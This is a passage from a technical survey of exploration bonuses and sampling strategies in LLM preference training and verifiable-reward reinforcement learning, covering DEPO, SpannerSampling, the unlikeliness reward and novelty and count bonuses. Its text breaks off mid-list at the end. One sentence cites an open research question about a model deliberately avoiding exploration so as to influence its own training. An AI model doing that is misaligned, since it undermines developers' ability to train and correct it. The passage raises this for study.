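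A separate test better supports the idea about opponents. With ordinary iterative DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a third-round win rate of 91.2% and an average reward of −0.02. Drawing the second response from the base model instead gave 89.4% and −2.63. (The ablation table swaps the two rewards, but −0.02 matches the same DPO run in the main results.) With the base model as the opponent, the policy's rewards hardly changed between rounds two and three, as one would expect if it learned little from the comparisons it won.

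### Choosing which pairs to label

Uncertainty about comparisons can also guide labelling without entering the policy's training objective. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used Gemini Nano to write 100 responses to each prompt. They trained ten small reward networks on the labels, keeping each network's weights close to their random starting values. The networks' predictions differed where data were scarce.

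The best scheme, double Thompson sampling, picks a network at random and takes the response that network scores highest, then repeats this until it has a second, different response. Over five runs with simulated raters, it needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that randomly chosen pairs reached with 30,000. Choosing the pair on which the networks disagreed most worked well early but later fell behind, perhaps because it used labels on responses already known to be poor.

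Asghari and colleagues later used the disagreement rule with 100 networks while also training the policy. One of their prompts asks whether a remark about water intake is positive or negative. Among sixteen sampled answers, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". Likelihood alone would not separate these cases, since a rewording can be as unlikely as a different answer. The extra networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters. The paper projects a thousandfold saving in labels, but it does so by extrapolating to a million labels from much smaller experiments.

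An answer with probability 0.001 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 samples, so these systems can rarely choose it.

### DEPO's elliptical radius

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, include the uncertainty in the training objective. They object that earlier bonuses are averages over the policy's own responses, and that such averages are hard to estimate from a limited history. An unusual but good approach may appear once and lose its comparison. Training then makes it less likely, so it may not appear again for many rounds, and the mistake persists.

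DEPO represents each response by a vector φ of 512 numbers. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the response, and the method averages its last hidden states over the tokens and compresses the result with a fixed random projection. A pair of responses has the feature vector ψ = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′). As in COPO's theory, the past comparisons go into a matrix

V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ,

and the uncertainty about a new pair is the radius

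b = c · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where c sets the scale. If rewards are linear in the features and c is large enough, the true reward gap lies within b of the estimated one with high probability.

Suppose there are two features, detail and formality, with λ = 1 and c = 1, and 99 past pairs differed by one unit in detail and not at all in formality. V is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in detail alone has a radius of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in formality alone has a radius of 1. For a difference of 0.6 in detail and 0.8 in formality, the radius is √(0.36/100 + 0.64) = 0.80. Comparing three pairs that differ by one unit in formality alone would reduce the radius for formality from 1 to 0.5. The coefficients that remain credible form an ellipse, narrow along detail and wide along formality, hence the name "elliptical".

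The matrix also records how features occur together. If the more detailed response was always more formal by the same amount, the data would determine the combined effect of the two features but not which of them people liked.

The radius therefore measures how poorly past comparisons determine the difference in reward between two responses, whereas likelihood measures how often a model writes a response. A common formal answer can have a large radius if nobody has compared it with an informal one, and a rare rewording can have a small radius. Like a count bonus, the radius can also be large for gibberish.

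If the estimated reward gap is −0.5, the estimated chance of winning without a bonus is 38%. Adding a radius of 0.1 to the gap raises that chance to 40%, and a radius of 1 raises it to 62%. DEPO's theoretical bonus averages this optimistic win rate over responses from the policy and the sampler, so it extends POPO's bonus with an allowance for uncertainty about each pair.

### What the practical loss does with the radius

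Like SE-POPO, DEPO avoids sampling during gradient steps. Its practical loss, written as a quantity to minimise, is

L_DPO(π) − α Σ σ(β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + b(x,y,y′)),

where the sum runs over past pairs and y′ is the sampler's response. The log-ratio has the opposite sign to the one in SE-POPO. As printed, the loss raises the likelihood of the sampler's responses. The theoretical bonus implies a minus sign, so this may be a misprint.

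The sign matters because the radius of a past pair doesn't depend on the policy being trained and affects training only by changing the slope of the logistic function. At a log-ratio of zero, the slope is 0.25 with no radius, 0.20 with a radius of 1 and 0.10 with a radius of 2. With a minus sign, training would lower the probability of the sampler's response less when the comparison is uncertain, which fits the aim of not abandoning that response too soon. Training with the printed plus sign would instead raise the probability of uncertain responses less than that of well-understood ones.

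Either way, the effect in the experiments was probably tiny. Zhang and colleagues scale the radius so that its median over past pairs is about 0.02, and a shift of that size changes the slope by at most 2%. A radius ten times the median changes it by only about 20%.

### The data-dependent bound

The regret theorem assumes diverse comparisons. In every round, whatever has happened before, the average of ψψᵀ over new pairs must be at least γ in every direction. Preference regret over T rounds is then at most

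Õ( √T · log(|R|/δ) + e^{O(S)} · √d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²) ),

where S limits the length of the reward's coefficient vector. Without the diversity assumption, the second term becomes e^{O(S)} · d · √T.

Under Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions, the first bound's leading term can't be tighter, although they present the bound as potentially tighter. They require ψ to have length at most 1, so the average squared lengths along all d directions add up to at most 1. Each is at least γ, so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. With d = 512, the term √d/γ² alone is at least 5.9 million, ignoring constants. Assuming a lower bound of γ in every direction is also demanding, because the policy must keep producing pairs that vary in every direction, which is what an exploration bonus is supposed to bring about.

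The factor e^{O(S)} brings back the exponential dependence that SE-POPO removed. V gives a comparison the same weight whether its outcome was nearly certain or close to 50/50, so every radius must be widened to cover the least informative case.

### DEPO's results

The DEPO experiments follow the SE-POPO set-up, with the same kind of base model, prompts and oracle. The table shows scores after three rounds, with the spreads reported in the DEPO paper, which doesn't give the number of runs.

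| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 72.5 ± 0.66 | 91.2 ± 0.47 | 77.38 ± 0.62 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 72.9 ± 0.57 | 91.6 ± 0.35 | 78.41 ± 0.46 |
| SE-POPO | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 73.2 ± 0.54 | 92.4 ± 0.67 | 77.63 ± 0.49 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 74.1 ± 0.53 | 92.8 ± 0.39 | 78.39 ± 0.42 |

DEPO leads SE-POPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by less than 1 point on the other three measures. It also scores highest on MT-Bench, at 8.45 against 8.38. Its scores on MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA are within 1.5 points of every baseline's.

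The choice of β may account for DEPO's lead. DEPO's main results use β = 0.03. At β = 0.1, its win rate on AlpacaEval prompts is 92.3% and its average reward is 0.59, almost the same as SE-POPO's 92.4% and 0.60. The baselines may have used β = 0.1, since their AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are within 0.04 points of the single runs that Chen and colleagues reported at that value, much closer than expected from the stated spreads. If so, the comparison favours DEPO because its β was tuned.

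On held-out prompts, DEPO's win rate is 74.1% at the default bonus weight α, 72.2% at a tenth of the default and 72.4% at twice the default. The average reward at a tenth of the default is −3.89, far below the −2.36 of DPO, which has no bonus. This is puzzling because a weaker bonus should bring the results closer to DPO's. In a further test, 0.02 was the best of three scales for the radius, but there was no run with only the radius removed from the bonus.

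Zhang and colleagues also measured how widely the collected pairs spread across the feature space. The ten strongest directions held 69% of the variation under DPO, 62% under XPO and SE-POPO, and 59% under DEPO, which suggests slightly broader coverage. They report an effective dimension of 73% of the maximum for DPO and 81% for DEPO, but these figures can't be right under their definition. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, as under DPO, the effective dimension is at most 10/0.69², or about 21, which is 4% of the maximum of 512.

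DEPO's win rate was 92.5% when both responses were drawn from the current policy and 91.7% when the second came from the base model, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about samplers. This may not be independent evidence, however, because the average rewards when using the base model, −4.09 in round two and −2.63 in round three, are identical to those in the earlier paper's test of DPO.

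The last experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using the program that passed more tests as the preferred response. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones on the first attempt. The best scores among DPO, XPO and SE-POPO were 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. These are DEPO's largest gains, but they are reported without any measure of spread. The untrained model also reportedly scored lower on medium problems (3.8%) than on hard ones (6.9%), which casts some doubt on the figures.

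The DEPO paper reports no running times, but the radius should take little memory or computation. A 512 × 512 matrix takes about 2 megabytes in double precision, and a standard formula updates its inverse after each comparison instead of recomputing it from scratch. The features come from hidden states that the frozen model already computes when it evaluates a response's likelihood.

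## How much the base model must already cover

The guarantees for XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO bound the number of labels a learner needs or the reward it loses while learning, but not the computing time needed to find each round's policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts labels and computation separately. It concludes that a learner can manage with few labels even if the base model almost never gives a good answer, but that its computing time must grow as good answers become rarer.

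### Paying for every draw

In this setting, the learner can find out about a response only by drawing it from a model, and each draw counts as one unit of computation. Foster and colleagues prove their lower bounds even for learners that may sample from any policy they specify, while their own algorithm samples only from the base model. The labels are numerical rewards. The algorithm also works with preference labels, but the number of labels then grows exponentially with the reward range.

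The policies have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β),

where φ is a vector of d features and θ a vector of d coefficients. Foster and colleagues assume that the optimal policy π* has this form, which makes differences in reward linear in the features. They measure coverage by

C_base = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

A high C_base means poor coverage. C_base depends on the base model, unlike the coverability in XPO's guarantee. If good answers have a probability of one in a million under the base model and the optimal policy nearly always gives a good answer, C_base is about a million. A learner sampling from the base model would then need about a million draws on average to get a good answer.

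As in the analysis of greedy sampling, the KL penalty keeps this ratio below exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1, the optimal policy gives a single one-in-a-million answer a probability of 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. A small β therefore makes the search harder as well as more valuable.

### The hidden answer

The lower bound comes from an example with one prompt. The base model writes an uninformative answer with reward 0 almost every time, and a hidden answer with reward 1 with a small probability ε. It never writes any of the many other possible responses. The hidden answer's feature vector points in a random direction, while all other responses have features of zero. The learner has three ways to find the hidden answer:

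1. It can pick responses blindly and ask for their rewards, which takes a number of labels proportional to the number of possible responses.
2. It can sample from the base model, which takes about 1/ε draws.
3. It can guess a direction θ and sample from π_θ. This raises the odds of the hidden answer by more than a factor of 2.7 only if θ agrees with the hidden direction by more than β, and a random guess does so with probability at most exp(−β²d/2).

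Failed attempts don't help, because the uninformative answer looks the same for every hidden direction. Foster and colleagues conclude that a learner that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses needs a number of draws at least proportional to the smallest of C_base, exp(β²d/2) and exp(1/(2β)).

This bound describes how the number of draws required grows in the worst case. With 4,096 features, the size of the hidden state that COPO uses, the bound is highest at β = 1/16, where it is only about 3,000 draws, ignoring constants. It would reach a million draws at about 21,000 features.

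### SpannerSampling

The algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of labels low by drawing many responses and labelling few of them. It measures uncertainty about a pair with the same kind of elliptical radius as DEPO, and works in two phases:

1. For each prompt, draw pairs from the base model until one has a radius above a threshold ν. Label that pair, add it to the data and go to the next prompt. If no pair qualifies within a set number of draws, label nothing.
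2. Fit a reward model to all labels. Draw one response from the base model and another from a policy that favours high estimated reward, label both, and repeat.

Each pair labelled in the first phase reduces the uncertainty in some direction, so only a limited number of pairs can qualify for labelling, however many the algorithm draws. The number of draws it needs depends on coverage. If the optimal policy would generate some unfamiliar kind of response half the time, the base model generates it with probability at least 1/(2·C_base), so the algorithm will probably find one within a few times C_base draws.

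In the second phase, the algorithm sets the estimated reward advantage to zero wherever the radius exceeds ν. This is the reverse of an optimistic bonus, because it doesn't reward a response for being uncertain. It also stops an unreliable estimate from making the new policy too different from the base model. The algorithm can then produce the policy's responses by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its estimated reward.

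Foster and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε doesn't depend on C_base. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it is

T_data = R_max² · d² / (β · min(ε, β)),

and the number of draws is C_base · (R_max²/β²) · T_data².

SpannerSampling thus matches the lower bound's linear dependence on C_base, but the other factors are very large. With only ten features, a reward range of 1 and β = ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 labels and 10¹⁰ · C_base draws. With C_base = 1,000 and 10,000 rounds in the second phase, the algorithm's constants imply that the final policy also needs about 2.5 million draws to produce one response.

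Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the idea on real models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They drew a pool of responses to each problem and represented each response by its average hidden state. They then repeatedly picked the response least like those already chosen and sent it to an automatic checker. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, choosing responses this way made checking over 50% more efficient than choosing at random on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. For protein sequences, where a structure-prediction model's confidence scores replaced laboratory tests, the average number of checks before a success fell from 240 to 6.7.

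The method reduces the number of checks needed, but Tuyls and colleagues state that it takes no less computation than ordinary sampling, since the good response must already be in the pool. It gave the weakest models no benefit or made them worse. It also didn't help with pools sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent responses look novel too.

### Why a better training objective isn't enough

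XPO, SELM and VPO change only the training objective, and then label responses drawn from the resulting policies. Foster and colleagues call such methods "proper". They prove that no proper method can always keep the number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and the required accuracy while also keeping its running time polynomial in those quantities and exp(1/β). With a reward range of 1, C_base is at most exp(1/β), so SpannerSampling satisfies both limits.

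The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle has many clauses, each requiring certain variables to be true or false, and the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. In the training problem, each clause becomes a response and the policy's parameters encode an assignment of the variables. A policy almost always writes a useless response unless its parameters satisfy a large share of the clauses. A proper method with few labels must therefore solve the puzzle to get useful labels. The result relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, an unproven but widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

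This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which bounds only the number of comparisons and assumes that the learner minimises the loss exactly in every round. The computation is spent on that minimisation. The normalising constants cancel in the DPO loss, so the learner needs only the features of responses it has sampled. XPO's term log π(ỹ|x) keeps the constant, which is a sum over all responses, sampled or not.

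A real language model computes log π(ỹ|x) directly, which would help greatly in the hidden-answer example. At the start of training, the gradient of the uninformative answer's log-likelihood has size ε/β and lies exactly along the hidden direction. With exact arithmetic, a single step on XPO's bonus would reveal this direction before the hidden answer had appeared. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that likelihoods may carry more information than their setting allows, and that lower bounds may then be harder to prove. Their case against XPO therefore depends mainly on the logic-puzzle result, which concerns worst-case features and policies of the form π_θ and doesn't show that training a neural network with XPO's bonus will fail on ordinary prompts.

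The result also doesn't rule out methods that draw many responses and choose which to label, as Asghari and colleagues do, because such methods aren't proper. This alone doesn't make them efficient.

Coverage also affects the number of labels needed when there is no bonus. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that ordinary online DPO improves its own coverage from round to round, but only if each batch is at least about as large as a coverage threshold. They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under two policies. For a threshold of 10,000, a target error of 0.1 and policies within a distance of 5 from the base model, their formulas give about 39,000 labels for online DPO and a million for offline DPO, ignoring constants and the number of features. They also describe a sampler that needs only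 two rounds and a number of labels that doesn't depend on coverage. But for every prompt it has to choose the most informative mixture from all possible responses, so it doesn't avoid the search problem for text.

### Reaching a rare answer in steps

An answer can be rare as a whole even though each of its steps is common. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The model would then produce the whole solution about once in a million draws. A learner that could check each step before continuing would need about two draws per step, or 40 in total.

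Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a second algorithm, which returns to partial responses and explores from there. Its computation depends on the largest ratio between the optimal policy and the base model for any single token or step. In the example, this ratio is about 2, compared with about a million for the whole solution. The algorithm needs no labels for individual steps, but it does need the optimal policy to have a simple linear form at every step, which may not hold even when the reward is linear. They consider the result a proof of concept because its other factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

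Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, obtain a similar contrast by assuming that a checker can judge partial responses. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. If the checker judges only complete responses and the base model is no better than chance, the number of checks can grow as kᴺ. If it judges every partial response, the number grows as N·k. For N = 20 and k = 2, kᴺ is about a million and N·k is 40.

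The first of these figures is a number of checks, so the claim that poor coverage needn't raise the number of labels doesn't always hold. Foster and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in d features, so a few well-chosen labels determine the rewards of all other responses. A checker that accepts only one exact response doesn't fit this assumption, because each rejection rules out just one response.

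Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also trained a small linear model on 32 kinds of prompt, with responses of 128 tokens. For four kinds, the correct response initially had a likelihood below 10⁻¹². This likelihood rose when they judged partial responses, but never when they judged only complete ones. Failure with complete responses was almost certain in advance, because about 128,000 attempts per kind give less than a one-in-seven-million chance of seeing the correct response. Learning from other prompts could have helped in principle, but these prompts had little in common.

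Easier tasks can also serve as intermediate steps. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) applies SpannerSampling to a series of increasingly difficult tasks, using the optimal policy for each task as the base model for the next. Because computation is linear in C_base, six stages that each make the right answers ten times as likely take about 6 × 10 = 60 units of computation, compared with a million for a direct search. But someone has to supply suitable intermediate tasks, and the learner has to be able to sample from each stage's policy with little computation. If every draw needed rejection sampling from the previous stage, the factors of ten would multiply instead of adding.

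### How rare is too rare?

If each prompt comes up only once, the eight draws in Dong and colleagues' recipe will more likely than not miss a prompt-specific answer whose probability is below about 8%. Drawing more responses lowers this threshold, but the compute required rises quickly. If such answers have a probability of one in a thousand, finding one for each of 20,000 prompts takes about 20 million draws, or 10 billion tokens if responses average 500 tokens. At one in a million, it takes 10 trillion tokens. For most training budgets, the practical limit for prompt-specific answers probably lies between these two probabilities.

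A bonus can reach beyond that limit only by making an answer more likely before anyone has seen it. This can happen if the answer shares features with responses that received good labels, or if the model can build it from steps it already takes fairly often. Gradient steps on XPO's bonus push an isolated answer roughly in proportion to its current probability, as in the three-answer example. The bonus is therefore most useful for answers that are uncommon but still likely enough to be sampled.

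Developers can also improve the base model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training improves coverage of good responses, and that coverage predicts success after further training better than pre-training loss. It also proposes choosing between versions of a model by their coverage.

In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the related open question of whether entropy bonuses or KL constraints could stop a model from deliberately avoiding exploration in training, without requiring too much extra data. The results on coverage don't answer this question because they assume that a model doesn't choose its samples to influence its own training.

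## Tests on problems with checkable answers

In mathematics, formal proofs and programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct. These problems test exploration more cleanly than preference training does, because a bonus can't raise the score by steering the policy toward answers that a reward model overrates. The checker rejects a wrong proof even if it is written in an unusual style.

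### From preferences to correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers can be checked. Each response gets its own reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, so RLVR doesn't use the preference pairs or Bradley–Terry model of RLHF. Checking an answer once determines its reward, so only the rewards of unchecked answers are uncertain. The sampling problem also applies to RLVR, as do the results on how lowering one answer's likelihood affects the others.

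Most of the evidence from problems with checkable answers comes from bonuses designed for RLVR. Tuyls and colleagues knew of no test of XPO, SELM or VPO outside RLHF, but GEB's mathematics experiment tests a bonus from the same family.

Many of these bonuses modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes a group of G responses, and response i gets the advantage

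A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the likelihood of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the likelihood of those with a negative one. If 2 of 8 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

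The usual measure of exploration is pass@k at large k. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 by making the policy more consistent on problems that the base model already solves occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when both get hundreds of attempts, training has added no newly solvable problems. Training can do more than sharpen, however. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model that writes program specifications solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 attempts after reinforcement learning, while the starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256.

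### The unlikeliness reward

The method most similar to a likelihood bonus in this setting gives correct answers more reward when the policy assigns them low probability. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) developed it in *Rewarding the Unlikely* for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and kept 200 other theorems for testing. Plain GRPO clearly improved pass@k up to k = 16, but it did worse than the base model at the largest values of k, which went up to 512.

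To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of 800 training theorems by their likelihood under the base model and checked which had become more likely after training. GRPO tended to raise the likelihood of proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. This matters for pass@k when k is large. Raising the chance of solving a problem by a fifth, from 1/2 to 3/5, adds ten percentage points to pass@1 and leaves pass@512 at almost 100%. The same relative increase from 1/512 hardly changes pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

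Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) point out one cause in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*. GRPO gives all correct responses in a group the same advantage, so if one method of proof appears seven times and another once, the first gets seven times as much total reinforcement.

He and colleagues counter this by changing the reward to

r_i = R(x,y_i) · (1 − β_rank · (G − rank(y_i))/G).

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the rank orders the responses in a group from most to least likely under the current policy. With the paper's β_rank of 0.25, a valid proof receives a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most likely response in the group and 1 if it is the least likely. Suppose only the most and least likely of four responses are valid. Under plain GRPO, both have an advantage of 1. With the unlikeliness reward, the least likely proof has an advantage of 1.19 and the most likely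 has 0.78.

Unlike XPO's bonus, the unlikeliness reward applies only to proofs that the checker has accepted, so it never rewards gibberish. For the same reason, it can't help the policy find its first valid proof of a theorem. It makes the policy keep rare valid proofs that plain training would neglect.

He and colleagues skip groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. They conclude that correctness still determines the direction of each update, but training can make a valid proof less likely. If 31 of 32 proofs are valid, the average reward is about 0.85 while the most likely proof earns only 0.76, which gives it a negative advantage. In one run, the number of different proofs per step fell at first and later recovered, which He and colleagues suggest may be due to penalties on dominant solutions.

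The table shows how many training theorems each version solved in one pass through the training set. "Updates" is the number of times the model trained on each batch.

| Method | KL weight β | Updates | Theorems solved (of 9,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
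| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness runs used a stronger KL penalty than the first GRPO run, so a direct comparison overstates the effect of the reward. With the same penalty and two updates per batch, the reward adds 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the total. Extra updates help because GRPO limits how far a response's likelihood can rise per batch. Once the most likely proofs reach this limit, further updates act mainly on the rarer ones. But each extra update adds about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise takes about 190, while the unlikeliness reward adds almost no time.

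On the 200 held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially raised pass@k at large k and slightly lowered it at k = 1 and k = 2. A control run with only the stronger KL penalty kept pass@k from deteriorating but brought no substantial gain over the base model, so the reward itself contributes at large k.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the full recipe reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out set, compared with 83.1% for the base model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own version trained with GRPO. On miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, the scores were 50.6%, 49.2% and 51.2%, in the same order. The full recipe therefore performs about as well as ordinary GRPO training on DeepSeek's unreleased data.

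Longer proofs are usually less likely, so the ranking may also reward length. Jin and colleagues avoid this by using the average surprise per token, and they limit the adjustment so that a correct answer never gets a negative advantage. When few attempts succeed, their method mainly reinforces unusual correct answers more and penalizes unusual wrong ones less. When most succeed, it mainly reinforces common correct answers less.

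They also show that an ordinary entropy bonus doesn't distinguish variety among correct methods from variety among errors. Suppose two policies are each right half the time. The first uses two correct methods with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01, and makes two errors with probability 0.25 each. The second uses the correct methods with probability 0.25 each, and makes the errors with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01. The two policies have the same entropy, but only the second regularly uses both correct methods. In their experiments with three models, GRPO with an entropy bonus kept entropy high but solved relatively few of the mathematics problems in repeated attempts. Their own method finished with the highest coverage of the three methods they compared throughout, though the untrained Qwen2.5-7B remained competitive when each model had many attempts.

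### Novelty from hidden states

Likelihood can't distinguish a new method from an unusual wording, so Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty from the model's hidden states. In one experiment, they sent the most unusual answers from a large pool to the checker first, which helped most on difficult problems. On the hardest problems in Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, this selection cut the number of checks Microsoft's Phi-4 needed to about a third. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token's.

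They then added the same measure to the reward in GRPO:

r_i = R(x,y_i) + κ · h_iᵀΣ⁻¹h_i, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ.

Here h_i is the average hidden state of response i, compressed to 32 or 128 numbers, and the sum over j covers all responses in the group. If seven responses have the same vector of length 1 and the eighth has one at right angles to it, then with λ = 1 the seven get a novelty score of 0.125 each and the eighth gets 0.5. In practice, the method first subtracts the group's average vector. Unlike COPO's counts, the scores don't depend on earlier rounds, so they measure a response's novelty only against the other responses to the same prompt.

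The bonus weight κ is 0.01 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the bonus has little effect in a group with both correct and wrong answers. When all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges these small differences to the size of an ordinary training signal. Most of the direct pressure toward novelty therefore probably comes from problems the policy already solves every time. Groups with no correct answer get no bonus, because Tuyls and colleagues found that it made results worse there.

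The tests used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with three seeds per training run and 256 sampled answers per test problem. Plain GRPO had higher pass@k than the base model at small k but lower pass@k at large k. With the novelty bonus, pass@k at large k was at least as high as the base model's. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 attempts with the bonus solved as many problems as 256 attempts with plain GRPO. The bonus reduced the number of attempts needed to match plain GRPO by a factor of 5.6 on MATH, another set of competition problems, and 13.4 on GSM8K. These factors can make small differences in pass@k look large, because pass@k hardly rises at large k. On GSM8K, the plotted scores range only from about 93% to 99%.

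At k = 256, the novelty bonus also beat the unlikeliness reward, which needed 2.1 to 4.1 times as many attempts to reach the same score. But on AIME, the unlikeliness reward was slightly better up to k = 64. To compare only the rewards, Tuyls and colleagues left out the stronger KL penalty and extra updates that He and colleagues recommend. The unlikeliness reward still had no effect when every answer in a group was correct, whereas the novelty bonus is strongest in such groups. Part of the bonus's lead may therefore come from learning on easier problems rather than from its better measure of novelty.

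Tuyls and colleagues argue that their method goes beyond sharpening. They sampled one response to each MATH test problem from the base model, a model trained with plain GRPO, and a model trained with the novelty bonus, then measured the average log-likelihood per token under the base model. The GRPO model's responses were more likely than the base model's own, and the bonus model's were less likely. The shift toward unlikely responses was larger on GSM8K. Averaging per token largely rules out response length as the explanation, whereas length could have explained the similar plot for GEB. But the shift shows only that the text is unusual for the base model. The pass@256 results are stronger evidence, and they show most clearly that the bonus prevents the losses caused by plain GRPO.

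The method takes about 1.37 times as long per training step, because the base model has to process every response. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar novelty reward for correct answers with restarting generation from promising partial solutions. On six mathematics benchmarks, it improved Qwen3-1.7B over GRPO by about 5 points in pass@1 and 7 in pass@16. The restarts are meant to help the model reach rare answers in steps, so these gains can't be credited to the novelty reward alone.

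### Counting final answers

Mathematics problems also allow real counts, because many differently worded responses end in the same number. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even with a large sampling budget, their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. They could therefore return to the classical bonus,

b(x,a) = min(1, 1/√N(x,a)),

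where N is the number of times the policy has given final answer a to question x.

GRPO at first solved training questions faster than repeated sampling from the base model, but it eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples. As training went on, the policy gave fewer different answers, even to questions it had never solved. Those questions produce no reward signal of their own, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved questions through the shared parameters.

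The simple count bonus increased the number of training questions solved but didn't consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that it wastes effort on wrong answers. Trying an option several times makes sense when rewards are noisy, but a wrong final answer is wrong every time, and it still earns a bonus of 0.5 after four tries.

They therefore tested two changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until it has appeared four times, then a negative one. The second drops the history and penalises answers that repeat within the current group. The table shows pass@1 / pass@32 in per cent at the end of training, averaged over three runs and tests from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition. The column headings give the model and the source of its training questions.

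| Method | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, DAPO | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Penalty on repeats | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

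The penalty on repeats has the highest pass@32 in all four columns, 1.4 to 4.8 points above GRPO. This lead appears late in training, when GRPO's answers become less varied. If each method stops at its best checkpoint, the penalty's pass@32 is within 0.5 points of GRPO's in every column, while the count bonus minus a constant still leads by 1.0 to 2.5 points in pass@1. Stopping GRPO early therefore gives most of the penalty's benefit at large k, but not the count bonus's improvement in pass@1.

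Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. It solved more of these questions with either modified bonus than with GRPO. This is the most direct evidence here that a bonus can help a policy reach answers its base model hardly ever gives. However, training on these questions did not meaningfully improve test-set results with any of the methods. Counting final answers also works only where few answers are possible, which excludes proofs, programs and most conversation.

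Another option is to optimise pass@K directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* recommends this partly because exploration bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. The credit for a correct answer is the probability that K − 1 other attempts would all fail. With K = 8, the credit is 0.93 if the policy solves the problem 1% of the time and 0.008 if it solves it half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems. But all correct answers to the same problem get equal credit, so this objective doesn't favour rare methods over common ones, whereas the unlikeliness reward does.

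### Exploring with a separate model

A policy that pursues novelty may get worse at things the checker doesn't measure. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum avoid this risk by exploring with a model that they later discard. Each round has four steps:

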